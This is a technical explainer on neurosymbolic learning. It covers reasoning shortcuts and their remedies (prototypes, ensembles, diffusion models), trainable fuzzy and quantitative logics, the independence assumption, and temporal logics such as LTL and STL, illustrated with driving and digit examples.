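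Without concept labels, developers can train several models to high accuracy and compare the concepts they learned. If the task has no shortcuts, perfectly trained models must agree on the concepts, so disagreement suggests a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are correct, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

### Changing the rules or adding tasks

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective, and the functions the network can compute. Each remedy changes at least one of these.

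The driving rules allow a red and a green light at the same time, but a developer could add a rule that forbids this. On an image with a pedestrian and a green light, an extractor that mislabels the pedestrian as a red light would then violate the new rule if it also reported the green light. The extractor could still make the error without violating the rule by omitting the green light, and the rule would have no effect on images with no light in view. Some tasks don't allow this kind of fix, since adding a rule to arithmetic, for example, would change its meaning.

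A second task on the same images constrains the concepts as a stricter rule would, because they must now satisfy both tasks. The digit reader trained on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. If it must also state whether the first digit is larger, it reads 3 and 2 as 1 and 4 and wrongly answers no, which rules out this shortcut. But reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 still gives the right answers on both tasks.

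Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product instead. A network that exchanges 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still passes, although they state that only the correct reading remains. A sum of 9 and a product of 20 force the digits to be 4 and 5, but neither depends on their order. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison together removes this exchange too, but each additional task needs its own labels, and nobody yet has an efficient way to design a set of tasks that is certain to work.

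### Changing the training objective

The most direct remedy is to label concepts and penalise the network when it gets them wrong. This removes any shortcut that misreads a labelled combination. A flexible network can still fit the labelled combinations and misread the rest, and the 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA have more than two million combinations. Developers can save effort by labelling only the concepts that the system must not confuse, such as pedestrians and red lights.

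*Reconstruction* needs no concept labels. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the concepts, and training penalises the difference between the two images. Suppose a digit reader reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Both training sums, 2 + 3 and 4 + 5, still come out right, but the symbol 4 stands for both 5s and 2s. The decoder receives the same symbol for both digits, so it cannot redraw both correctly and the penalty stays high. If each digit has its own wrong symbol, however, the decoder can learn to draw, for example, a 4 whenever it receives a "3". Reconstruction therefore prevents two digits from collapsing into one concept, but allows a one-to-one relabelling that keeps every sum correct. It is also hard to use on street scenes, where a decoder cannot redraw a pedestrian unless something first separates the person from the background.

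*Contrastive learning* has a similar effect without a decoder. It trains the network to assign the same concepts to two altered copies of an image, such as a digit shifted slightly to one side, and different concepts to different images. This discourages the network from reading both 3s and 5s as 4, but again does not prevent a one-to-one relabelling. Contrastive learning is not formally guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts, and the alterations must preserve the meaning of the image, which excludes turning a 6 upside down because it becomes a 9.

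Other penalties act on the network's confidence. *Entropy maximisation* encourages the network to spread its predictions over all concepts across a batch of images, which works against collapse but doesn't help it identify which concept is which. *Smoothing* prevents the network from being certain about any image. This excludes every deterministic shortcut, but the network can still split its probability evenly between "red light only" and "pedestrian only". Smoothing also conflicts with training on concept labels, which rewards certainty.

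*Abductive learning* works backwards from the output label to the most plausible concepts that would explain it under the rules, then trains the network on those concepts. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can lower the risk of a shortcut, but the chosen explanation may still be wrong.

### Changing the network

If the same network reads each digit separately, it can no longer swap the two digits. Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview that for digit addition with complete data, this change alone removes every shortcut. It does not prevent misreadings that are the same in every position, such as reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 in XOR. Using this method on a street scene requires first locating the objects, either by drawing boxes by hand or by running an object detector, whose mistakes then enter the training.

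Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change how the network connects to the rules. They encode rules and constraints together in a single matrix and tie network outputs one-to-one to logical statements. They conclude that how a system couples its rules to its network is critical to reducing shortcuts. According to the theory, all inference layers have the same deterministic shortcuts, but this result suggests that training may reach them more easily with some layers than with others.

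### Using a handful of labelled examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia found a way to get much more out of a few concept labels. Their network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. For each concept, the average of the points for its labelled examples is the *prototype*. A new image probably shows the concept whose prototype is nearest:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

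Here *z* is the point for image *x*, *m* with index *c* is the prototype of concept *c*, and the sum runs over all candidate concepts. If the only candidates are "3" and "8", at squared distances of 1 and 3, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

In an ordinary network, an unlabelled image affects training only through the rules, so thousands of such images can outweigh ten labelled ones. With prototypes, each correction also depends on how close the image already is to each prototype, so the labelled examples influence what the network learns from every other image.

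Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled ten images for digit addition and nine for Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes. For BDD-OIA they labelled 126 images with all 21 concepts. They compared prototypes against standard training and against networks pretrained on the same labelled images. For the digits and shapes, the pretraining also used more than 150 altered copies. The table shows F1 scores for concepts on a scale from 0 to 100.

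| Task | System | No concept labels | Pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition (MNIST-EvenOdd) | DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Digit addition (MNIST-EvenOdd) | Semantic loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| Digit addition (MNIST-EvenOdd) | Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Coloured shapes (Kand-Logic) | DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Coloured shapes (Kand-Logic) | Semantic loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
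| Coloured shapes (Kand-Logic) | Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

The digit results are strong, and the gain comes from the prototypes, since pretraining on the same labels does far worse. On the coloured shapes, pretraining does nearly as well as the prototypes, so most of the gain there comes from the labels themselves.

Prototypes doubled the concept score on the driving task and cut collapse from 0.82 to 0.35. However, the resulting score of 16 is too low to justify trusting a pedestrian detector, and the reported spread of 15 points is almost as large as the score.

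The theory behind the method may explain the difference. If all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, one labelled example per concept reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling every image would. Handwritten digits meet this condition fairly easily, but pedestrians vary in size, clothing and lighting, and their images also contain other parts of the street scene. The method also needs examples of nearly every concept. With DeepProbLog on the coloured shapes, leaving one concept without examples lowered the score from 94 to 65, and leaving out two lowered it to 42.

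Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested older remedies on the digit task. With DeepProbLog, reconstruction alone gave a concept score of 7. Entropy maximisation alone gave 1, and so did labelling every 4 and every 9. Combining these last two gave 96, the same as prototypes, but the same combination reached only 31 with the semantic loss. Remedies that fail separately can therefore succeed together, though a combination that works in one system may not work in another.

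### Flagging concepts that may be wrong

When no practical remedy removes every shortcut, a system can at least flag which of its concepts are doubtful. Ideally, the car would assign high confidence to green lights, which it has learned correctly, and low confidence to its distinction between pedestrians and red lights. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems assign high confidence to both. Most also rely on the independence assumption, which generally prevents them from expressing this uncertainty without making their outputs less reliable.

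*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, 2024) uses an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Training rewards the networks for learning different shortcuts. Suppose that three of five networks classify a pedestrian as a red light and the other two classify it correctly. The average gives "red light" a probability of 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.4, which correctly reflects uncertainty about the concept. All five networks still stop the car, so that output keeps its probability of 1. They also agree about green lights, because no shortcut affects that concept in this example.

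In the published experiments, bears made concept confidence better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the concepts were right, without lowering accuracy. According to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, it improved calibration more than other standard ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. It requires several extractors instead of one, though five to ten were enough in practice. The flag can still fail if all the extractors learn the same wrong concept.

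*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) presents NeSyDM, a method that needs only one extractor. It starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps, taking into account those it has already revealed. For example, if two bits have an XOR of 1, the model may first reveal the left bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it can then set the right bit to the opposite value. The two readings that fit the label each get a probability of 0.5, and the two that don't fit get 0. Each step treats the remaining concepts as independent, so the method can reuse existing techniques for fast inference, while the sequence as a whole captures how concepts depend on each other.

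van Krieken and colleagues report strong calibration and the best accuracy among comparable neurosymbolic systems, on tasks that include driving and planning a path across a map. The 2026 overview adds that NeSyDM matches or beats bears on calibration and on concept accuracy for unfamiliar data. Developers of both methods are among the overview's authors, so an independent comparison would be welcome. NeSyDM also remains costly. Its training needs samples of concepts that are consistent with the known output, and drawing these exactly is NP-hard in general, so large tasks require approximations.

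Flags are most useful for deciding what to label next. In the experiments with bears, asking people about the most uncertain concepts corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than relying on an ordinary model's uncertainty did. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino calculated that with *k* wrong namings and *r* possible names, a developer needs at least log*ᵣ*(*k* + 1) answers, rounded up, about what an output should mean. Their four-digit task has seven wrong namings and four names, so the minimum is two answers, and two are enough. Learning that the first output means 0 leaves two of the eight namings, and learning that the second means 1 leaves only the correct one.

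### Renaming the concepts afterwards

Renaming a network's concepts after training, by comparing them with a few labelled images, can correct some errors. If a digit reader reports every 4 as 8 and every 8 as 4, swapping the two names fixes it completely.

Renaming fails when the network has merged concepts. The car's "red light" output responds to both red lights and pedestrians. A developer could accurately rename it "reason to stop", but it still couldn't serve as a pedestrian detector because it doesn't distinguish the two. Renaming also fails when the meaning of an output depends on what else is in the image. Marconato and colleagues think a network is unlikely to avoid these problems by chance, although some published systems have relied on renaming.

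Renaming works better when combined with remedies that prevent merging. Reconstruction and contrastive learning leave one-to-one relabellings in place, which renaming can correct if each concept keeps the same meaning in every image.

### Borrowing concepts from pretrained models

Vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned images, are another source of concepts. A developer can ask such a model whether an image shows a pedestrian and use the answer as a cheap label. Developers have good reason to expect sound answers about simple properties, because a model has to distinguish red from green and round from square to match millions of captions to images. Its training therefore resembles concept labelling and learning many tasks at once.

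In 2025, Debole and colleagues and Wüst and colleagues found that vision-language models can fail to identify even some basic visual concepts, according to the overview by Marconato and colleagues. The overview, updated in August 2026, still advises caution and warns that labels from these models can add substantial noise to training. The models have improved quickly, so error rates from 2025 probably overstate the problem for the best current ones. But a model with better average accuracy can still make systematic errors. If it consistently fails to label people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, every member of an ensemble trained on its labels may learn the same mistake, and their agreement will make the concept look reliable. Only labels from another source, such as people checking a sample of images, would reveal the error.

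## How logic changes when it is made trainable

Training a neural network relies on gradients, which measure how a slight change to each adjustable number in the network would affect the loss. The training procedure uses them to change those numbers so that the loss falls. True-or-false logic provides no useful gradient. If a self-driving car stops whenever its estimated probability of a red light is above 0.5, lowering that probability from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change the action, so the gradient is zero. At exactly 0.5 the action switches abruptly, so the gradient is undefined.

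Most systems avoid this problem with a *relaxation*, a smooth numerical function that replaces the logic during training. Others keep the logic exact, which takes more computing time.

### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic lets a statement take any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). If A has the value *a*, "not A" has the value 1 − *a*. "And" and "or" have many definitions, and the table gives the three standard ones with their results for two simple formulas.

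| Logic | A and B | A or B | "A and A" at *a* = 0.5 | "A or not A" at *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | *ab* | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gödel | the smaller of *a* and *b* | the larger of *a* and *b* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | *a* + *b* − 1, but at least 0 | *a* + *b*, but at most 1 | 0 | 1 |

When every value is 0 or 1, all three agree with ordinary logic. In between, formulas that are equivalent in ordinary logic can have different values. For example, "A and A" should have the same value as "A", but when A is 0.5, product logic gives "A and A" a value of 0.25. Gödel logic correctly gives 0.5, but it also gives 0.5 to "A or not A", which should be true whatever A is. A developer who accidentally states a rule twice, or rewrites it in a tidier form, may therefore change what the network learns.

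Logic Tensor Networks, which learned shortcuts in the parity and addition tests of 2023, belong to this family. They represent each object as a list of numbers and each property or relation, such as "is a chair", as a neural network that turns those numbers into a truth value. Fuzzy operators combine these values into a truth value for each rule, and the system is trained to increase that value.

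*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives an example in which the method works as intended. A network scores one object 0.9 for being a chair and a second object 0.95 for being part of it. It scores the part 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". The rule states that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. With product operators, the largest gradient, 0.77, raises "cushion", while "armrest" gets 0.43. The rule therefore moves the network towards the more plausible answer even though the part has no label.

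### Which side of an "if" gives way

Rules of the form "if A then B" are harder. Take half of the driving rule, "if there is a red light, then stop", in a system whose network outputs both values. Ordinary logic reads this as "no red light, or stop", and the product operators turn it into

$$1 - a + ab$$

where *a* is the truth value of "red light" and *b* that of "stop". Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, so the rule has a truth value of 0.58. The gradient for *a* is *b* − 1 = −0.7, and the gradient for *b* is *a* = 0.6. Training can satisfy the rule by stopping or by denying that there is a red light, and here it pushes harder towards denial. If it could adjust the two values directly in tiny steps, "red light" would fall to 0 while "stop" had only reached about 0.64. The rule would then be completely true.

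The other operators give different gradients for the same numbers. Łukasiewicz logic gives −1 for the red light and 1 for stopping. The Gödel version of "not A or B" gives −1 for the red light and 0 for stopping.

Denying the "if" part of a rule is often the right correction, though. van Krieken and colleagues discuss the rule that all ravens are black. If a network reports a non-black raven, it is more likely to have mistaken something else for a raven than to have got the colour wrong, because most things in the world are neither black nor ravens. In one of their experiments with product operators, 99% of the total push against the "if" part went in the right direction, compared with 72% of the push in favour of the "then" part. Most dashcam images presumably contain no red light, so denial would usually be correct there too. But it is wrong for the images that do contain one, which are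 the images the rule was written for.

A further problem is that when a rule covers many objects, most or all of them may get no gradient. Łukasiewicz logic evaluates "all ten objects satisfy the rule" by adding the ten truth values and subtracting nine, with a floor at zero. If each value is 0.89, the sum is 8.9, the result is 0, and no object gets a gradient. Only one in *n*! combinations of *n* truth values gives any gradient, which for ten objects is about one in 3.6 million. Gödel logic always gives a gradient, but only to the object with the lowest truth value, which may well be a genuine exception to the rule.

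The 2020 experiments tested these operators on handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images. The rules stated, for instance, that two images of a zero show the same digit. Without rules, the network recognised 95.2% of the test digits. Using a single logic gave 96.5% with product operators, 95.3% with Gödel and 94.9% with Łukasiewicz. The best result, 98.0%, came from combining a larger set of rules with a mixture of operators from different logics, although that mixture does not obey the usual logical laws. A purely neural method had already reached 98.9% with 100 labelled images.

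### Logics designed for training

According to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), fuzzy logics are the best understood of the trainable logics because logicians studied them long before anyone trained networks with them. The rest come from machine learning, where the priority was useful gradients. The two aims conflict, and Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that the conflict is unavoidable. They considered three properties that one might want from "and":

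- *Idempotence*: "A and A" has the same value as "A".
- *Associativity*: the grouping of "A and B and C" makes no difference.
- *Shadow-lifting*: the operation is smooth, and raising either input always raises the result, so neither input is ever without a gradient.

No operation on numbers can combine associativity, idempotence and shadow-lifting. Suppose an operation ∗ had all three. Associativity and idempotence give *a* ∗ (*a* ∗ *b*) = (*a* ∗ *a*) ∗ *b* = *a* ∗ *b*. Because raising the right-hand input always raises the result, different right-hand inputs give different results, so *a* ∗ *b* must equal *b*. The same argument from the other side shows that it equals *a*, which is impossible when *a* and *b* differ. Gödel's minimum lacks shadow-lifting, the product lacks idempotence, and a plain average lacks associativity.

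Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a logic called QLL that gives up idempotence in a controlled way. Its values run from minus to plus infinity, and lower means truer, as with a loss. "And" is a smoothed maximum:

$$\frac{1}{p} \log\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right)$$

With *p* = 5, the value of "A and A" differs from that of A by about 0.14, and this error shrinks as *p* grows. If the two parts of a conjunction have values of 0.5 and 0.1, then at *p* = 5 the more badly violated part (0.1) gets 88% of the gradient and the other still gets 12%.

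QLL was compared with four fuzzy logics and two logics from machine learning, DL2 and a version of Signal Temporal Logic (STL). In one test, the rule required a digit reader to keep giving the correct digit the highest score even when each pixel changed by up to 0.2. The table shows the share of test images for which an automated search found no violation of the rule, and the share for which a verifier, a program that checks every permitted change, proved within 30 seconds that the rule holds.

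| Training | Accuracy (%) | No violation found (%) | Proved (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

Anyone who relied on the search would have picked a fuzzy logic, but the verifier found violations for nearly all of those images. The search probably missed them because it follows gradients. In fuzzy logics and DL2, the gradient vanishes as soon as the rule is satisfied, so a search that starts from a satisfied rule has no direction to follow. Training then has the same problem, because it relies on the search to find violations to learn from.

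QLL clearly did best, but its 46.0% result varied by 23 points between training runs, and its inventors ran the comparison. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative, with small networks and simple rules, and they can't fully explain QLL's advantage. On a rule without any "and" or "or", STL and QLL both reached 93.4% proved and DL2 reached 24.2%, so some of the advantage seems to come from the range of values rather than the logical operators.

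### Rules as penalties

The semantic loss avoids this distortion because it depends only on the probability that the rule holds. Equivalent formulas therefore give the same loss. For example, if A has a probability of 0.5, so does "A and A".

Like every method that puts the rules only into the loss, it also encourages compliance without enforcing it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* and count loss penalties as encouragement. The rule is one term in a sum, so training can produce a network that violates the rule in some cases but predicts the labels more accurately. Giving the rule more weight shifts this trade-off but does not remove it.

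A low average loss can also hide a serious violation. If the semantic loss is 0 on 999 training images and 1 on the last, the average is 0.001, but the network obeys the rule on that last image with a probability of 0.37. The loss is computed only during training, so nothing checks the rule on images of new streets.

A perfect score also doesn't rule out a shortcut. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that sees images of three digits and has to read them so that the first two add up to the third. With no other labels, it can read every image as 0 and always satisfy the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0.

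To guarantee that the outputs follow the rules, developers have to apply the rules again when the system makes its predictions. DomiKnowS, one of the frameworks compared in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025), can do this with integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. It finds the highest-scoring combination of outputs that the rules allow. This enforces the rules, but it can do so by changing the wrong output. Suppose the network gives 0.55 to "red light" and 0.8 to "go", and there is no pedestrian. Multiplying the probabilities, "red light, go" scores 0.44, but the rules forbid it. "Red light, stop" scores 0.11 and "no red light, go" scores 0.36. The system therefore changes "red light" to "no red light" and drives on, which the rules allow.

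### Exact reasoning and its price

DeepProbLog's reasoning layer leaves the logic intact and still provides gradients, but its sum over concept vectors can be too long to compute quickly. If each of *n* concepts has a probability of 0.5, the sum equals the number of satisfying vectors divided by 2ⁿ, so any fast way to compute it would also be a fast way to count those vectors. Counting them is #P-complete, like counting shortcuts, and computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast in all cases.

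Many practical rules are much easier than the worst case. DeepProbLog first compiles its rules into a decision diagram, which splits the problem one concept at a time, and then turns the diagram into a circuit of sums and products. For the car, with probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, the circuit computes

$$p(\text{stop}) = 0.9 + (1 - 0.9) \times 0.2 = 0.92$$

The car should stop if there is a red light, or if there is no red light but a pedestrian is in the road. These two cases cannot both occur, so their probabilities can be added without double counting. Adding the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 directly would give an impossible 1.1. With thirty possible reasons to stop, the circuit needs only about thirty such steps.

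This works because the rule splits neatly into cases. When many concepts constrain each other at once, the circuit can grow exponentially, and building it may take too much time or memory. Marra and colleagues note that newer software runs circuits in parallel on graphics processors, which speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't make the circuits smaller. They also reject the general claim that such systems cannot scale, and point to approximations.

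Scallop, another framework that Sinha and colleagues compare, saves time by keeping only the most probable results. If a system kept only the red light as a reason for the car to stop, it would compute 0.90 instead of 0.92. The difference is small, but the calculation would omit "pedestrian", so this image would no longer train the pedestrian concept at all.

Some algorithms instead compute upper and lower bounds on the answer, narrow them step by step, and can stop at any time. After examining the red light alone, such an algorithm can place the probability of "stop" between 0.9 and 1. Because these bounds are guaranteed, a developer can decide whether they are narrow enough, although on a hard problem they may stay too wide to be useful. The A-NeSI method trains a second neural network to imitate the reasoning. This produces answers quickly, but it replaces exact reasoning with a learned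 approximation, so developers have to test how accurate the approximation is on the kind of data the system will be used on.

A more attractive compromise is to approximate only during training. In work on protein design that Marra and colleagues describe, training replaces the sum over all combinations with many small local calculations, while an exact solver makes the predictions. This method has scaled to samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. The solver's predictions always satisfy its rules, although bad approximations during training may still cause the network to learn the wrong thing.

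The logic does not need gradients of its own. In EM-NeSy, any reasoning program can compute the probability of each concept given the label, and the network then trains on those probabilities as if they were labels. For the car image labelled "stop", the targets would be 0.98 for the red light (0.90 divided by 0.92) and 0.22 for the pedestrian. If the reasoning is exact, this produces the same gradient as working backwards through the circuit. Other methods run a solver twice with slightly different inputs and estimate a gradient from the change in its output, which requires extra solver runs and gives a less exact signal.

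### What independence rules out

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 in the circuit relied on the independence assumption, which prevents a system from representing some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two images of binary digits have the XOR label 1, so the digits must be (1,0) or (0,1), and nothing in the training data favours either reading. The system should give each reading a probability of 0.5, which means each digit has a 0.5 probability of being a 1. But if the digits are treated as independent, multiplying these probabilities puts 0.25 on all four combinations, including the invalid (0,0) and (1,1), so the correct label gets only 0.5. The system can raise this to 1 only by giving one of the two valid readings a probability of 1.

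van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such a system 20 times. It learned the correct labels every time, and in 11 of the 20 runs it had confidently swapped all the zeros and ones.

They also proved how general the problem is. The possible groundings assign a set of concept vectors to each image. An independent model can spread its probability over exactly these vectors only if the set comes from fixing some concepts and leaving the others completely free. It can represent every possible weighting of the vectors only if there are at most two, and two vectors must differ in a single concept. Few realistic tasks meet these conditions. In the driving task, an image of a pedestrian might mean "red light only" or "pedestrian only", which differ in two concepts. An independent model that gives each concept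 a probability of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.25 to neither being present, and therefore to "go", with a person in the road. It can be unsure about the pedestrian and still certain to stop only if it is completely sure of the red light.

In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues argued that assuming independence biases networks towards overconfidence. They used the rule that a red and a green light are never on together. An independent model satisfies this rule with certainty only if it rules out one of the lights, even without evidence about which one is off. Faronius and Dos Martires replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that the training had included only examples that obey the rule. When they added images with both lights on, labelled as violations, an independent model learned to recognise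 each light almost perfectly. A network with one output for each of the four combinations did worse, because it learned to use a single output for all three permitted combinations.

The reply is correct about that task, but the task has no shortcuts, because a labelled violation can only mean that both lights are on, which shows the network what a lit lamp looks like. XOR has no such example. Faronius and Dos Martires also point out that DeepProbLog is a full programming language, so it can express any dependence between concepts. For XOR, a program could toss a hidden coin and choose (1,0) for heads and (0,1) for tails. The 2025 paper accepts this but answers that somebody has to write the coin into the program, which people rarely do in practice. Marra and colleagues take much the same view, that independence is a modelling choice and the negative results apply to the systems that make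 it.

The independence assumption is useful because it reduces the number of outputs a model needs. An independent model of the 21 driving concepts outputs 21 probabilities per image instead of one for every combination. Independence also lets a circuit multiply its inputs as above. Some specially structured circuits handle dependent concepts efficiently, so fast inference doesn't strictly require independence, but few systems use these circuits. The ensembles of bears and the stepwise predictions of NeSyDM also avoid the assumption.

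In the 2025 experiments, dropping the independence assumption was not enough by itself. The table compares an independent model with a *sequential* one, which predicts the second digit given the first, and a *joint* one, which has an output for each combination of digits. "Spread" means that the loss rewards equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

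| Model | Loss | XOR: label accuracy (%) | XOR: calibration error of concepts (%) | Traffic lights: concept accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic | 99.8 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Independent | Spread | 51.5 | 28.7 | 46.3 |
| Sequential | Semantic | 99.9 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Sequential | Spread | 99.9 | 10.2 | 88.8 |
| Joint | Semantic | 99.7 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| Joint | Spread | 99.7 | 6.6 | 75.7 |

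With the semantic loss, the sequential model is as overconfident on XOR as the independent one, although it can represent uncertainty. It does so only when the loss rewards it for spreading its probability. The same reward lowers its concept accuracy by 11 points on the traffic-light task, where the data determine the right answer. A developer therefore has to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing the loss.

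## What logic can and cannot express about space and time

The driving system's knowledge is a single formula over a fixed list of true-or-false concepts, and Marconato and colleagues base most of their account of reasoning shortcuts on tasks of this form. Such a formula cannot represent where a pedestrian is, how fast the car is moving or how long the light has been red. "Pedestrian present" is true both for a child one metre from the bumper and for a crowd at the far end of the street.

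Adding concepts helps only up to a point. If a developer divides the road ahead into a grid of 10 × 10 cells and gives each cell its own "pedestrian" concept, one image needs 100 concepts, and ten seconds of video at ten images per second needs 10,000. The rules then apply only to that grid and that length of video.

Logics of time and space avoid such lists, because one formula can cover every moment or any pair of regions. They still have limits of three kinds, and it matters which one a developer has run into. Sometimes no formula of a logic can state the rule, so the developer needs a different logic. In other cases the formulas exist, but checking whether they contradict each other takes too long or is impossible for any program. A fact may also be missing because nobody wrote it down, even though it is easy to state and reason with.

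### Periods of time

In 1983, James Allen published a way to reason about periods of time without knowing any clock times. Any two periods X and Y stand in exactly one of thirteen relations. The table lists seven, and the other six are the inverses of the first six.

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X precedes Y | X ends before Y begins |
| X meets Y | X ends at the moment Y begins |
| X overlaps Y | X begins first and ends partway through Y |
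| X starts Y | Both begin together and X ends first |
| X during Y | X begins after Y and ends before it |
| X finishes Y | Both end together and X begins later |
| X equals Y | Both begin and end together |

Suppose a car's braking *meets* its standstill, and the standstill falls *during* a red-light phase. The braking ends at the moment the standstill begins, and that moment lies inside the red phase. The braking may have begun before the light turned red, at the same instant, or afterwards, so it *overlaps* the red phase, *starts* it, or falls *during* it. The other ten relations are impossible. *Neuro-Symbolic Spatio-Temporal Reasoning* (Lee, Sioutis and colleagues, 2022) explains that inferring the possible relations in this way, called composition, is the core operation of the field.

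Statements about time become hard to check together when they contain "or". If two ambulances cannot use the same bay at once, either the first visit ends before the second begins or the second ends before the first begins. Each such pair doubles the number of combinations. Vilain and Kautz showed in 1986 that checking whether a set of statements like these can all be true together is NP-hard. The problem is also NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is always fast.

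The thirteen relations form 8,192 sets, each standing for a statement such as "precedes or meets". In 1995, Nebel and Bürckert identified 868 of these sets, including the thirteen single relations, for which a fast method always works. They also proved that adding any other set makes the problem NP-complete again. The ambulance rule is not among the 868. A developer can still state it exactly, and a solver will often handle a few dozen visits, but there is no guarantee that it will handle the next schedule.

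### Steps in a sequence

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, treats time as a sequence of steps. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, among them "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "next" (○) and "until". Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024), in *NeSyA*, use the rule that if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step:

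$$\Box\,\big((\text{tired} \lor \text{blocked}) \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\lnot\,\text{fast}\big)$$

The system converts the rule into an *automaton*, a small machine that is in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state with each new image. This one needs three states: no warning, warning, and rule broken. A warning in the last image has no consequence because no image follows it.

Suppose a network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for "tired" and 0.3 for "blocked". The probability of a warning is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. If the network gives the second image a probability of 0.3 for "fast", the car has broken the rule with a probability of 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258 and obeyed it with a probability of 0.742. Thirty images with three concepts each allow about 10²⁷ sequences of concept vectors, but the system only has to update three numbers per image. The result is exact as long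 as the concepts are independent within and across images.

LTL originally described systems that run forever, but recordings end. Lorello, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *LTLZinc*, point out that this difference changes what some formulas mean. On an endless sequence, "◇□ parked" means that the car eventually parks for good, and "□◇ parked" means that it parks again and again. On a finite sequence, both mean only that the car is parked at the last step. A developer who copies such a rule from a textbook on endless systems and applies it to ten-second clips therefore checks only the last step of each clip.

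LTL cannot express some simple patterns. Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula can state that *p* is true at every even step, with no condition on the odd steps. A formula with *n* "next" operators has the same truth value on all sequences in which *p* is false at exactly one step and more than *n* steps come before it. But the property holds if that step is odd and fails if it is even, so no formula of any length can express it.

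LTL can easily state strict alternation, in which *p* is true exactly when it is false at the next step. Requiring a sensor to test itself at every second step is a different rule, because it allows extra tests in between, which strict alternation forbids.

An automaton with two main states, one for odd steps and one for even steps, can check the sensor rule. Lorello and colleagues note that, on finite sequences, LTL can express only some of the patterns that automata can recognise. De Giacomo and Vardi closed this gap in 2013 with linear dynamic logic, which can express all of them. Checking whether its formulas are satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL, so the greater expressiveness doesn't raise the worst-case complexity class. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, but the known methods for solving them can take exponential time.

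### Seconds and metres

LTL measures time in steps, not seconds. If each camera image is one step and the camera takes ten images per second, "stop within two seconds" becomes "stop within 20 steps", which a developer can write with nested "next" operators. If the manufacturer then fits a camera that takes 30 images per second, the same formula requires a stop within two-thirds of a second.

Metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches time limits to the operators. Signal temporal logic, published by Maler and Ničković in 2004, also compares measured quantities with numbers. In this logic, a developer can require that whenever the distance *d* to an obstacle is below 10 metres, the speed *v* falls below 1 metre per second within two seconds:

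$$\Box\,\big(d < 10 \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,2]}\; v < 1\big)$$

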